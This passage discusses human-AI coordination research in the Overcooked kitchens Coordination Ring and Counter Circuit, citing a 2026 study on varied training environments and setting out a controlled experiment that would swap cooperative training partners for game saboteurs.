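Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested six agents with 73 human teammates in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including CoMeDi. Its training partners came from ordinary self-play, so they had no incentive to sabotage. But the agent and its partners had also trained in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens, and the agent had learned to predict what would happen next. It had never trained in either test kitchen, whereas the CoMeDi agent had trained specifically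 for each. Varied training environments may therefore matter at least as much as a safeguard against sabotage.

### What a clean test would vary

None of these experiments changes only the amount of sabotage. To isolate its effect, researchers could start with eight skilled partners that cooperate with outsiders, then make a saboteur from each. The saboteur would follow the original policy until its teammate did something that a copy of that policy almost never does. It would then stand in front of the plate dispenser for the rest of the game. Each saboteur would have nearly the same convention and self-play score as its original.

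The researchers would then train ego agents with none, two, four or all eight of the partners replaced by saboteurs, using the same learning method and number of games. They should also try adding saboteurs to all eight cooperative partners. If replacing partners did harm but adding saboteurs did not, the problem would be the loss of useful practice with the cooperative partners. If adding saboteurs also did harm, sabotage would be interfering with learning or using up games that the ego agent needed.

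Ego agents that learn only by imitating self-play recordings would be a useful control. The recordings would be almost identical with and without saboteurs, so the agents should do equally well in both cases. Any large difference would show how much scores vary by chance.

The test partners should include people, scripted agents and self-play agents from other research groups. Researchers could also test with saboteurs, but should report those scores separately so that skill at handling sabotage doesn't raise an agent's overall rank. They should repeat the whole experiment with several independently generated sets of training partners and treat each set as one observation, because thousands of games with a single set can't show whether another set would give the same result.
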